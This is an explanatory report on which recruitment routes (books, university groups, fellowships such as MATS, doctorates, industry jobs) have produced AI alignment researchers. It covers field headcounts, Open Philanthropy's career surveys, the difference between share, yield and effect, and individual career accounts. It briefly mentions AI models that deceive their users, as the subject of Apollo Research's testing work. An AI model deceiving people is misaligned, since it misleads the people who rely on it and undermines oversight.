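# Which recruitment routes have produced productive alignment researchers?

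## What counts as a recruitment route, and as a productive alignment researcher?

AI alignment research is technical or conceptual work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It is part of the wider field of AI safety, which also includes governance and preventing misuse. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a 2026 guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, estimates that the number of people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025.

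Some of these people drifted in from neighbouring subjects as AI became news. Others came through recruitment programmes. 80,000 Hours credits such efforts with much of the growth, though it has a stake in the answer because its own advice service is one of them. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety work and pays for many of the programmes. Whether that funding adds researchers the field would otherwise have lacked depends on how one defines a route and a productive researcher, and people in the field use both terms loosely.

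### The work and the number of people doing it

80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* describes technical safety work as ranging from experiment to theory. Experimenters work on existing models, for example by looking inside a neural network for the causes of its behaviour (interpretability) or testing whether a model can deceive its users. Theorists prove theorems and reason about systems that nobody has built yet. The work is also divided between research leads, who propose projects and set direction, and contributors, who carry the projects out and are often software engineers by training. A recruitment route may be good at supplying contributors but poor at supplying leads.

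The most usable recent headcount is Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. McAleese used an AI research tool to help find safety organisations, visited their websites, and guessed how many full-time equivalents each employed (two half-time researchers make one). His total for September 2025 was 620 full-time equivalents at 68 active technical organisations, up from about 300 in 2022. This includes work on AI security and testing models for dangerous abilities, as well as alignment in the narrow sense.

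McAleese's guesses are rough. He put the UK's AI Security Institute at 50, Anthropic at 40 and OpenAI at 15, and he entered Apart Research twice, once at 10 and once at 40. An academic who commented on the post raised the more basic objection that it counted people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, when plenty of relevant work goes on elsewhere. McAleese agreed. University groups account for only about 130 of his 620, and the count probably leaves out a professor who publishes on the robustness of neural networks but never uses the word "safety".

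Other estimates vary widely around his. Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote that he was "pretty confident" the people working on misalignment number in the thousands rather than the tens of thousands, based on his knowledge of the organisations rather than a count. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, guessed that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. Counting authors gives a much larger number. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a co-authorship study, found 4,564 authors with more than one paper, 22% of all authors in its data. That implies more than 20,000 people with at least one paper, though the data include AI ethics, a large literature with different concerns.

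Part of the spread comes from disagreement over what "alignment" means. In June 2026 Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett, who work on AI safety but say they don't work on alignment, published *PSA*, a short post arguing that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. They listed the Alignment Research Center, probably one newly announced group, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered academics and independents. A researcher replied that methods for supervising and understanding today's models count too, and that a few hundred people do what he would call "direct alignment work". Nguyen and Barnett then conceded that their original title had been needlessly provocative and that they were unsure where to draw the line. If alignment means making any AI system do what people intend, superintelligent or not, the researcher's position is stronger.

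So a few hundred people in 2026 is a reasonable figure for direct alignment research. For technical safety as a whole, 600 looks like a minimum, and the true number may be in the low thousands. This uncertainty matters for any claim about recruitment, because a programme with 200 alumni now doing research would account for about a third of McAleese's 620 but about 4% of the 4,564 repeat authors.

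### The routes, in the order a person might meet them

A route is any path by which a person comes to do alignment research. Six kinds cover most careers.

- Books and online writing, including forum posts and podcasts. These are often where people first meet the argument that advanced AI could be dangerous.
- University groups and introductory courses, in which newcomers read and discuss the basic material. Harvard's AI Safety Student Team is a university group, and BlueDot Impact is a non-profit that teaches online courses.
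- Research camps and technical bootcamps. A camp puts newcomers into small teams with a research project, and a bootcamp drills them in the engineering skills that experiments on AI models require.
- Research fellowships, which are paid programmes of a few months in which a newcomer does research under an established mentor. The largest one devoted to alignment is MATS, which began in 2021 as SERI MATS and whose initials long stood for ML Alignment and Theory Scholars.
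- Doctoral labs, where a student spends several years on research under a professor. According to 80,000 Hours, the vast majority of research leads have a PhD.
- Jobs in the technology industry, from which an engineer or scientist moves across to safety work. 80,000 Hours tells strong software engineers that they could apply for contributor posts straight away, even without a background in machine learning.

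These categories overlap. Garg's December 2026 comparison of the projects on offer at four programmes, *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, counts AI Safety Camp as a fellowship alongside MATS, SPAR and Pivotal. The distinction is clearer between routes designed to recruit safety researchers and the doctorates and industry jobs that exist for other reasons. Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) catalogues programmes for people outside the usual academic and corporate hiring pipelines, most of which require neither a PhD nor earlier publications in machine learning. People who have a PhD or a job at an AI company may never need such a programme, so a history of the field written by the programmes can easily omit them.

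Researchers often enter the field through several routes. A student might read an essay at nineteen, join a campus group, take an online course, spend a summer as a fellow, start a doctorate and then leave it for a job at an AI company. Each of these six steps could correctly be counted as a recruitment route. This is why the percentages in surveys of what brought people into the field can add up to far more than 100, and why a programme's alumni list cannot by itself show that the programme recruited the people on it.

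Completing a recruitment route also does not necessarily make someone a working alignment researcher. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate from Kairos and Constellation, which run programmes for newcomers, that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026. That is more than three times the number of technical researchers McAleese found in the whole field the year before.

### Four measures of a productive researcher

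A job in the field is the easiest thing to check, because a staff page or professional profile is enough to confirm it. But employers hire people based on what they expect them to contribute, so counting jobs gives equal weight to a researcher whose work changes how others think and one whose projects all fail.

Publications are a more direct measure of the work, but they leave out unpublished work, which in alignment may be a lot. One commenter on the Nguyen and Barnett post said that people who make commercial models more honest learn a good deal about supervising more capable systems but don't publish it. An engineer at an AI company could be among the most useful people in the field and have fewer publications than a second-year doctoral student.

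Senior researchers can consider unpublished work and qualities that counts don't measure, such as good taste in problems. But they disagree about what is worth doing. 80,000 Hours warns prospective researchers that, whatever they work on, somebody in the field will probably think it useless. Someone who shares Nguyen and Barnett's first view of alignment would exclude most of the people who would count under the view in the reply. A mentor's high rating of a fellow may therefore partly reflect agreement between them.

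Founding an organisation or a research agenda is the most demanding of the four. A founder creates jobs for other people, and a new agenda can occupy dozens of researchers for years. But counting founders gives each one the same weight. McAleese's table lists Orthogonal with one person and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, with 31. A fellowship that produced the founder of either could report one new organisation. Founding also depends on getting funding, and many excellent researchers never want to run anything.

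It is much safer to count someone as a productive researcher if they do well on two or three of these measures than if they do well on only one. Finding out how noisy the measures are would require data on the same people over several years.

### Share, yield and effect

Suppose a field has 100 productive researchers. Route A, a popular book, reaches 1,000 people, and 20 of them become productive researchers. Route B, a small fellowship, takes 50 people, and 15 of them do.

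A route's share is the fraction of productive researchers who passed through it. Its yield is the fraction of the people on the route who became productive. Route A has the larger share and Route B has by far the larger yield, so admirers of each can quote a true number in its favour. Neither number gives the effect, which is the difference the route made compared with what would have happened without it. The same results fit very different effects:

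| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| People on the route | 1,000 | 50 |
| Productive researchers among them | 20 | 15 |
| Share of the field's 100 | 20% | 15% |
| Yield | 2% | 30% |
| Effect, if 5 of A's and 13 of B's would have got there anyway | 15 | 2 |
| Effect, if 18 of A's and 5 of B's would have got there anyway | 2 | 10 |

Even in the case that favors Route A, where it adds 15 researchers and Route B adds 2, the fellowship adds more per person, with 4 extra researchers for every 100 participants against 1.5 for every 100 readers. A funder would also need to know the costs. A route can also drive potential researchers away, and lists of alumni don't record those losses. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a poor introduction to the field may put people off, and that the most capable may be the easiest to discourage.

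The same guide contains a real example of the difference between yield and effect. BlueDot Impact has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety jobs, including in governance and organising. That is a yield of about 14% on the loosest of the four measures. 80,000 Hours assumes that the courses made each of those people around 10% more likely to join the field, and concludes that BlueDot deserves credit for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The logic is sound, but the result depends on that assumption. At 2% it would be 20 careers, and at 50% it would be 500.

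The calculation leaves out what would have happened to the same person, or the same job, without the programme. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it, for example by comparing applicants just above and just below an admission cutoff.

Selection effects and survivorship bias make a raw comparison of routes misleading. A selection effect is a difference in outcomes that arises because a programme admits people who were already likely to succeed. Route B's 30% might reflect good teaching or merely good admissions, and the more applicants a fellowship turns away, the harder it is to tell which. Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions only from the people who remain in view. A survey of working researchers will find many who praise the route they took, but it will miss everyone who took the same route and left the field. 80,000 Hours admits that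 people who never get involved are hard to survey. Garg reports months of mostly unsuccessful applications for research assistant jobs in AI safety, and a study that sampled only the staff of safety organisations would miss applicants in that position.

Displacement happens when a programme's graduate takes a post that an equally good person would otherwise have filled, so the programme changes the graduate's career without changing the field's output. 80,000 Hours thinks the problem is often small, because the best candidate for a post tends to be well ahead of the second best and some employers fail to hire anyone. Even if that is right for senior posts, it could be wrong for junior ones.

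Output is heavy-tailed when a few people produce a large part of the total. 80,000 Hours believes that talent is often like this, and the authorship data are at least compatible with it, since 78% of authors have a single paper. Heavy tails make small programmes very hard to judge. If one of Route A's 20 researchers did work worth more than that of the other 34 people in the example combined, that single reader would make the book the better route by any measure of total output.

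## What do people in the field say brought them into it?

The simplest way to estimate a route's share is to ask people already in the field what brought them there. Open Philanthropy did this in 2020 and 2023. In both years, respondents answering without a list of options named student groups and 80,000 Hours more often than any other organised influence. In 2023 only 2% named MATS (then SERI MATS). But the surveys covered people working on all kinds of global catastrophic risks, and even the 2023 survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022.

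### Whom the funder asked

In 2020 Open Philanthropy sent an invitation-only questionnaire to 242 people, and 217 completed it for a $200 fee or a donation of the same size. It probably took each of them about three hours. Advisers in fields such as technical AI safety, biosecurity and community-building suggested people whose careers they expected to do a lot of good, and Claire Zabel, who led the funder's grantmaking in this area, applied her own judgement to the list. Under the guidance, advisers had to be willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation rather than lose a person they suggested from the field. Some of the advisers worked for organisations that the questionnaire asked about.

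So the respondents had at least impressed senior people, which is one measure of a productive researcher. But many of them weren't researchers, let alone alignment researchers. Eli Rose, who designed the survey with Zabel, sorted them by the work they seemed likely to do (Rose 2021, *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*). The categories included technical AI work, AI policy, research on which global problems matter most, and building up effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. A large group had no clear direction yet.

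The 2023 survey had 329 respondents. Asya Bergal, who works on the team that ran both surveys, published its main results in 2026. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) describes the respondents to the two surveys as including employees of AI companies, staff of technical and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. They also included staff of "capacity-building" organisations, the funder's term for groups that recruit and train people. Bergal's team found respondents ad hoc, partly through these capacity-building organisations.

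The sample is large for such a small field. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that AI safety had about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022, counting both technical and non-technical work. But a recruitment programme helped to find the people in the sample, and people found that way are more likely than others to have come through such a programme. A larger sample chosen the same way would have the same bias.

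### The four most important influences

Open Philanthropy's 2020 questionnaire asked respondents to think back over their teenage years, then the years since, then the people who had mattered to them, and to write down anything that had increased the good they expected to do. For the main question, they picked the four factors from their notes that had increased it most. The 2023 version asked for the top four influences on the respondent's current career. Neither version gave a list to choose from, and answers in 2023 included "my partner" and "inherent curiosity".

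These are the organised influences that bear most on the routes into alignment, as respondents named them in 2023:

| Influence | Respondents naming it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx (effective altruism conferences) | 38 | 12% |
| Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford | 9 | 3% |
| Redwood Research, a safety lab | 9 | 3% |
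| – of which its MLAB and REMIX bootcamps | 7 | 2% |
| ESPR, a summer programme for teenagers | 7 | 2% |
| SERI MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course | 5 | 2% |

Respondents also named authors, led by Eliezer Yudkowsky at 11%.

60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding, and 80,000 Hours now cites the result as evidence that fieldbuilding works. But the 60% is a share of people, each of whom could list up to four influences, so it reveals little about how much of the credit belongs to these grantees. If everyone listed four influences and each person in the 60% named a single grantee, grantees would make up only 15% of the influences listed. Friends, books, parents and temperament could account for the rest.

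The 2020 respondents made 867 listings. Roughly 38% were specific people, organisations, pieces of writing or meeting places that Rose could identify. Counting vaguer answers such as "EA community", 45–50% of listings had a clear connection to effective altruism or related ideas. The others ranged from medical school to "my mom". Of the credit that Rose could assign to something specific, about 40% went to organisations, 30% to individual people, 15% to writing and 10% to groups and discussion platforms. Local and student groups still ranked first as a single item because the organisations' 40% was spread over many names.

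The two years can't be compared line by line. The funder published only the top ten for each of its 2020 measures, to avoid embarrassing the low scorers, and it counted shares of listings, while the 2023 table counts shares of people. The order at the top is similar. In 2020 the Centre for Effective Altruism (which runs the EA Global conferences), the Center for Applied Rationality (which runs workshops on reasoning) and the Future of Humanity Institute came third, fourth and fifth by raw count, though each was named by fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents (under 8%). In 2023 the conferences alone had 12%. The conferences may have grown more important, or the second sample may have contained more conference-goers.

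The 2020 survey also asked respondents to rate 34 named influences. Open Philanthropy gave an influence 10 points if it had helped a lot, 3 if it had helped and 1 if it had helped slightly, and subtracted the same amounts for harm. Zabel and Rose had thought it plausible that a few efforts would score more than 100 times as high as the others, but the best scored about 40 times as high as the worst, and none got more than 10% of the points. When Open Philanthropy asked respondents how it could attract more people very like them, 126 answered, and no single proposal dominated.

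Credit was more concentrated among the groups themselves. Respondents mentioned 66 of them, and Rose found that university groups received 64% of the points that went to groups. Those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 44%. These four may have been better or older, but the advisers also knew many people from famous universities. Of the respondents, 44% had taken their first degree at one of the world's top 15 universities, compared with about 15% in a broad survey of effective altruists in 2019. A fair number of respondents had also founded or run the group they credited. Some of them said that running it drew them further in, but for others the group may have been more a result of their interest than a cause of it.

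### How the question and the sample change the answer

Open Philanthropy's own rank depended on how the question was asked. It came first or second when respondents chose from the list of 34 influences, but 13th or 15th when they answered from memory. Student and local groups did better from memory, coming first or joint first, than from the list, where they came fourth or seventh. Rose looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about 20% contradicted themselves by naming one organisation, work or group among the most important factors in their lives and later ranking a different one above it.

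Rose suspected that some people who were asked whether an organisation had helped them instead said whether they liked it. Respondents also knew that the funder was asking and that the survey wasn't anonymous to it, and many of them worked in a field that depends on its grants. This makes the unprompted answers safer to rely on, but they depend on memory, and a retreat or a conversation with a famous researcher is easier to remember than three years of learning to write good code.

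The 2020 instructions made ordinary training even less likely to appear. Respondents were asked to name what had set them apart from people of similar ability and background, and to leave out anything true of most such people, such as "went to university". Among gifted science students, a doctorate or a software job may seem equally unremarkable. Although 39% of respondents held or were working towards a doctorate, those who followed the instructions might reasonably have left it out, even if it had taught them most of what they knew. We could therefore learn very little from a low count for doctoral labs and industry jobs in surveys like this.

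One employer, OpenAI, ranked high when Open Philanthropy weighted the answers by its advisers' private guesses at how much good each respondent's career would do, but much lower without the weights. OpenAI's employees tended to have large weights and to say that working there had increased their impact. Whether the company counts as an important route therefore depends on how much one trusts the advisers' guesses, which Rose describes as profoundly uncertain.

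The choice of sample can matter even more, as three results for 80,000 Hours show. In its own 2022 user survey, 61% of respondents called it the most influential resource for their careers. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, a much broader survey of effective altruists, 37% picked the 80,000 Hours website as one of the things that had most helped them do good. In the funder's 2023 survey, 20% put 80,000 Hours in their top four. The questions also differ, so the gaps aren't purely due to sampling, but citing only one of these surveys could still make the organisation look more or less influential.

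Survivorship bias affects all of these surveys. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose describes the 2020 results as primarily data about success stories, so they give some information about share but none about yield. The 2020 questionnaire included a question relevant to effect, whether another event would have had the same result, but none of Rose's four published measures of impact uses the answers.

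The surveys also reflect influences from several years earlier. According to Open Philanthropy, the median respondent in 2020 had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas in 2015, though the advisers were looking for people who had come to their attention since 2017. Rose estimated that two to four years usually passed between hearing of the ideas and becoming known to an adviser, and that most of the influences in the survey dated from 2015 to 2018. The 2023 survey would have had a similar lag. MATS was only about two years old then, and few of its alumni could have been established enough to appear in the sample. The number of people who named it, six, is therefore a poor guide to its importance at the time and almost no guide to its importance in 2026.

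Bergal writes that before 2023, many more of the people now doing important work came to AI safety through effective altruism. Newcomers today more often encounter AI safety directly. A student group that discussed global poverty and population ethics in 2019 may have recruited alignment researchers as a by-product, and its record may not predict how well a group that reads interpretability papers would recruit them.

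### Three careers

In the career accounts that Bergal collected from nine people for her 2026 post, the influences follow one another, and some would have had no effect without the earlier ones. Percentages don't show this because they treat each influence separately. Bergal chose the nine to support her argument that more people should work on recruitment, and says that they are partly cherry-picked. For most of them, she had Anthropic's model Claude summarise the life story and then gave the person's own view of what had mattered.

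Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In his first week at university in 2015, someone gave him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines more capable than people. He studied cognitive science and computer science, then took a master's degree and began a doctorate in machine learning, all to prepare for safety work. In 2022 the charitable Long-Term Future Fund gave him a grant to do safety research alongside the doctorate. He paused the doctorate, joined MATS in early 2023, decided that deceptive AI was the biggest problem and that nobody was testing for it, and founded Apollo.

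Four or five routes could be credited with recruiting Hobbhahn. He says that "Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", because the programme gave him time to develop a research agenda and he found his first colleagues there. He also says that an earlier grant had removed his excuses for not doing safety work, since the work no longer looked financially irresponsible. His testimony is strong evidence that MATS contributed to Apollo's founding, but much weaker evidence that it recruited him to the field, because by then he had been preparing for the field for more than seven years and already had funding to work in it.

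Neel Nanda, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, has written about how he entered the field. At 14 he read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction about scientific thinking, which led him to effective altruism. He went to ESPR at 17 or 18 and then joined the effective altruism group at Cambridge, but still expected to go into finance. In his second year, a call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him to find out what the work was like instead of waiting until he was certain. The call also put him in touch with people in the field, some of whom he already knew but had never thought to approach. After graduating he nearly took a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but instead spent a year on three safety internships.

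Nanda says his internships produced little useful research, and he calls the one at the Future of Humanity Institute "kind of useless impact wise". But the year gave him the sense that alignment was a real career with jobs in it. He then joined Anthropic, where he found a mentor in Chris Olah and discovered that he was well suited to interpretability. Judged by their publications, the internships would have looked like failures. If a survey asked Nanda what influenced him, he might name the call, the group or the internships, depending on what came to mind that day.

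As a student at Harvard, Adam Kaufman joined the AI safety team's reading group, where he made most of his close friends. At one of its retreats he talked to Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, in a hot tub. He applied to MATS, did the fellowship at Redwood, took time off from his degree and stayed on as an employee. Kaufman thinks the group, the hot tub conversation and the chance to intern at Redwood were each probably necessary, though the internship need not have come through MATS. If he is right, Redwood would not have gained him as an employee had any one of them been missing, so each could be given full credit for recruiting him. Adding up such credit across programmes would count some researchers more than once.

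Six of Bergal's nine describe taking part in a university group, and three went through MATS. Nine hand-picked people can't establish that MATS has become a more common route since the 2023 survey, where its figure was 2%, and one of the three is Ryan Kidd, who now directs it. The accounts are better evidence of the order in which these influences came. Reading or friends usually came first, then a group or event made working in the field seem like a real option, and a fellowship or internship led to the job.

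### Surveys and interviews of researchers alone

There is less evidence about technical researchers specifically. In about 2022, an interviewer at Nonlinear, an organisation that supports AI safety projects, asked eleven people how they had entered the field. All had studied science, mathematics or engineering. Three had dropped out of a doctorate, and nearly all the others had finished one or were working on it. Everyone knew of effective altruism or the related rationality community, and most were active in one or the other. Three people singled out *Superintelligence*, and three singled out 80,000 Hours' writing. Nonlinear notes that the sample wasn't random, and one of the eleven, Vael Gates, asked not to be counted as an AI safety researcher.

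Doctorates and industry jobs come up far more in these interviews than in the funder's results. William Saunders took a master's degree, learned machine learning during a year and a half at Google, and only then attended a summer programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations. He went on to an internship at the Future of Humanity Institute and a doctorate he didn't finish before joining OpenAI's alignment team. Ondrej Bajgar worked on machine learning at IBM and grew worried at the big AI conferences, where he saw a field moving fast with little thought for the long term. John Wentworth spent five years as a data scientist before attending the same summer programme as Saunders, in 2018, and getting a grant to work on alignment. People describe the years they spent learning their trade when an interviewer asks for the whole story, but tend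 to leave those years out when asked for four decisive influences.

Wentworth later mentored Kidd at MATS, so the programmes that brought in Nonlinear's interviewees also helped supply mentors for the next set of programmes. None of the surveys would record this indirect contribution unless a respondent named their mentor.

The largest survey specifically of alignment researchers didn't include a question about how they entered the field, judging by its published description. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, report on about 125 people, nearly all of whom their company, AE Studio, recruited through posts on the forum LessWrong. The questionnaire covered demographics, current role, engagement with the alignment community, personality and moral psychology, and opinions on alignment research. A question about routes into the field would have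 been useful because respondents came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood, METR and many smaller groups, and 18% said they were leading an organisation or helping to lead one.

One of AE Studio's figures helps show how dated the funder's surveys are. Only about 40% of its alignment respondents had been involved for two years or more, so the other 60% had arrived since early 2022, too late for most of them to have had much chance of appearing in the 2023 survey. A sample from LessWrong may contain too many newcomers, but even if their true share were half as large, the 2023 percentages would leave out a large part of the field as it stood a year later.

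No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked people across the field what brought them into it. The closest, described in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), asked 38 heads of AI safety organisations whom they wanted to hire and how applicants could improve. Individual programmes do survey their own alumni, but those people all took the same route.

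## How much have books and online writing recruited?

In Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey, 37 of the 329 respondents, or 11%, put Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing among the top four influences on their careers. Respondents named other authors much less often. Bergal's table of the results lists Will MacAskill's writing at 5%; Nick Bostrom's, Toby Ord's and Peter Singer's at 4% each; the blogger Scott Alexander's at 3%; and Cold Takes, the blog of Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, at 2%.

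Together these seven authors received 106 mentions, against 82 for university groups. Some respondents probably named two of them, so the share who named at least one could be anywhere from 11% to 32%. The total leaves out some online writing, because the table counts LessWrong (4%) under Lightcone, the organisation that runs it, and has no separate entry for 80,000 Hours' articles. But MacAskill and Singer are known mainly for writing about ethics and effective altruism, so their readers may have come to AI much later and for other reasons.

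These figures probably understate how many people first met the subject by reading. Respondents could give only four answers, so they might leave out a book they read at 15 in favor of the fellowship that got them their job. They may also have thought a book that all their colleagues had read wasn't worth listing. And people often get books from others. Someone gave Hobbhahn his copy of *Superintelligence*, and a later director of Harvard's student AI safety group received *The Precipice* when he arrived as a freshman. Either of them could reasonably credit the book, the person who gave it to him, or whatever he did next. Some bias also runs the other way, because people may name an author they love whether or not he changed their plans.

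### Researchers who credit a particular work

Yudkowsky's essays on LessWrong are mostly about how to reason well, though some argue that advanced AI is dangerous. Nanda traces his path into the field to Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Kidd, of MATS, read both the novel and LessWrong at school, but he didn't expect human-level AI any time soon until he came across the idea again through effective altruism around 2020. By then he was doing a doctorate in physics and had moved from climate activism to modelling nuclear winter. He turned to AI after reading *The Precipice*, Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival.

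In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* grant report, Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, wrote that a substantial number of the top people in his community had entered it through HPMOR, including some of the fund's grantees and managers. He gave no count, and the community he meant is wider than alignment research.

LessWrong has also served as a training ground. In the same round, the fund gave $30,000 to Alex Turner, a third-year doctoral student in computer science. Turner had reviewed mathematics textbooks on the site, asked its readers what to study next, and posted early ideas about how to limit an AI system's side effects. By the time of the grant, he had collaborated with DeepMind's safety team on that problem. Habryka's description is evidence of how Turner trained himself in public, not of what first interested him in alignment.

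The documented cases for *Superintelligence* (2014) are Hobbhahn and the three people who singled it out in Nonlinear's eleven interviews. For *The Precipice* (2020), they are Kidd and the Harvard student, who now works at OpenAI. Cases are harder to find for *Human Compatible* (2019), by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and *The Alignment Problem* (2020), by the writer Brian Christian. Neither author appears in the 2023 table, whose lowest entries have five mentions. Ord tied with Bostrom in that table, even though *The Precipice* was also quite new at the time.

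### Sending a novel to olympiad contestants

The 2019 grant report also describes the best-known attempt to reach future researchers with a book. Mikhail Yagudin asked for $28,000 to give printed copies of HPMOR to medallists at the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in St Petersburg. In practice, the books would go to all of the about 650 teenagers who took part, at up to $43 per four-volume set.

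Habryka recommended the grant. He argued that the novel teaches scientific thinking by showing characters form and discard hypotheses, and that its characters care about humanity's long-term future. Olympiad contestants are extremely able, and most haven't yet chosen a university. He thought the team, which he didn't know, was the weakest part of the case, but its coordination with the people behind a successful Russian printing of the novel reassured him. Mikhail Samin organized that printing, and his crowdfunding campaign paid for 21,000 copies. Samin has since denied any coordination.

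The grant drew heavy criticism. One objector saw no evidence that HPMOR would do more than a cheaper book about effective altruism or a free online talk, and doubted that olympiad winners needed lessons in reasoning. Others worried that 2,000 pages would scare off teenagers who might have enjoyed a booklet of the opening chapters. Habryka replied that the organisers had read the novel and were happy to give it as a prize, but wouldn't have given out advocacy. He also thought it would be wrong to try to persuade schoolchildren to join a movement. He was right, but this makes the grant harder to defend as recruitment, since a novel that barely mentions AI can produce an alignment researcher only if several other things happen afterwards.

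A private donor paid for the books before the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had to approve the fund's grants, had reached a decision. Scott Alexander later turned down a plan to give the novel to students in Bangalore because the earlier attempt had made so many people angry. A quieter version of the idea went ahead in 2021, when the EA Infrastructure Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grants included $5,000 for giving effective altruism books to people who had done well in Czech science competitions and AI classes.

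Nobody seems to have published a follow-up of the 650 contestants. Even the number who got a book is unclear, since *EGMO/IMO Reports* lists the 2020 IMO as an online event.

Samin's own project has kept better records. In December 2022 he began sending HPMOR to winners of Russian and international olympiads who asked for it, and he had sent 1,400 copies by August 2024, according to *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian*. His theory was that readers would pick up some of the novel's values, then get emails about 80,000 Hours and particular causes, and gradually become involved. Those emails didn't go out. In *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners*, Samin wrote that he had contact details for 1,500 recipients, including more than 60 medallists from the international mathematics and informatics olympiads, but no time to do anything with them. Some had received one email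 about the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for teenagers, and a couple of them became fellows. A commenter called the approach a "cult tactic". Samin answered that he wanted capable people to learn about the problem and be able to work on it if they judged it worthwhile.

Two former IMO medallists also joined the discussion. One saw no value in giving HPMOR to potential alignment researchers, and the other had got into AI safety partly because of reading it ten years earlier. In May 2026, Samin published data on what the olympiad winners think of the novel. A funder would most want to know how many of those winners now work on alignment, and how many similar students who never got the book do.

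### What researchers and newcomers found useful

In June and July 2022, the host of AXRP, a podcast of interviews with alignment researchers, ran a survey on 24 resources for learning about alignment. The invitation, *Quick survey on AI alignment resources* (2022), didn't name him and mentioned only an "external collaborator", because he didn't want respondents to go easy on his podcast. Respondents ticked every resource they had spent more than 30 minutes on. They rated each one from 0 to 4 for usefulness, and on the same scale for how likely they were to recommend it to a friend entering the field and to a professional, where 4 meant a chance of at least 80%. There were 99 usable sets of ratings. Of the people who gave their background, 68 were trying to move into technical alignment work and 30 were already paid to do it.

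The host multiplied each resource's average rating by the number of people who had used it to get a total.

| Resource | Total usefulness | Average usefulness | Professionals would recommend it to newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours podcast | 167 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| *Superintelligence* | 166 | 2.6 | 2.8 or less |
| Robert Miles's videos | 131 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Conversations with researchers at conferences | 107 | 3.1 | 2.8 or less |
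| AGI Safety Fundamentals course | 85 or less | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| AI Safety Camp | 85 or less | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| *The Alignment Problem* | 85 or less | 2.5 or less | 3.2 |

Dividing the totals by the averages shows that about 64 of the 99 had read *Superintelligence*, while at most 25 had been to AI Safety Camp. The camp was more useful per person, but the book reached far more people. Professionals didn't rank *Superintelligence* among their top recommendations for newcomers, even though it was one of the most widely used resources. By 2022 it was eight years old and didn't cover large language models, so its past success may be a poor guide to what a new reader should get.

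The sample was small, and people who had tried these resources and lost interest in alignment were unlikely to answer. The list also left out HPMOR and *The Precipice*, perhaps the two works with the clearest individual testimony. Usefulness also isn't the same as recruitment, since a researcher could learn a great deal from a book that she read only because she had already decided to enter the field.

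### The 2025 book and the video channels

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), came out in September 2025 and sold well at first. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it had reached eighth place in Apple's nonfiction chart, and second in the UK. But as Collier pointed out in *More Was Possible*, the book addresses the general public rather than people already deep in arguments about AI safety, and recruiting researchers may not be the best test of it.

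There is little evidence on recruitment either way. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, someone asked which projects had been big successes and how MIRI could tell. An employee, speaking personally, answered that the book "feels like a slam dunk" but gave no measure of its success. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who attended a talk and discussion about the book at Harvard in March 2026. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median probability given afterwards that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%. They had chosen to attend, and the survey covered their beliefs and priorities rather than their careers.

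Videos reach even more people. When the Long-Term Future Fund gave Robert Miles $39,000 in 2019, the videos on his own channel averaged about 20,000 views. He wanted to show technically minded young people that AI safety was a real field with hard problems and jobs. In 2025, 80,000 Hours started a channel called AI in Context, whose first long video retold *AI 2027*, a scenario about a rapid and dangerous advance in AI. The team expected at most 50,000 views. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) reports that the video had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of watch time by December 2025. It cost about $160,000 including staff time, or 11 cents per hour watched. A second video, about a serious failure of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, had 2.7 million views.

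Messinger says her team lacks good data on who is watching or whether the videos change anyone's behaviour. She thinks an hour of watching could be worth anything from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading 80,000 Hours' website. The effect is hard to measure partly because videos have different purposes. A commenter on *Rethinking the Impact of AI Safety Videos* distinguishes between introducing people to a topic, persuading them to act, and informing those already in the field, but view counts don't separate these.

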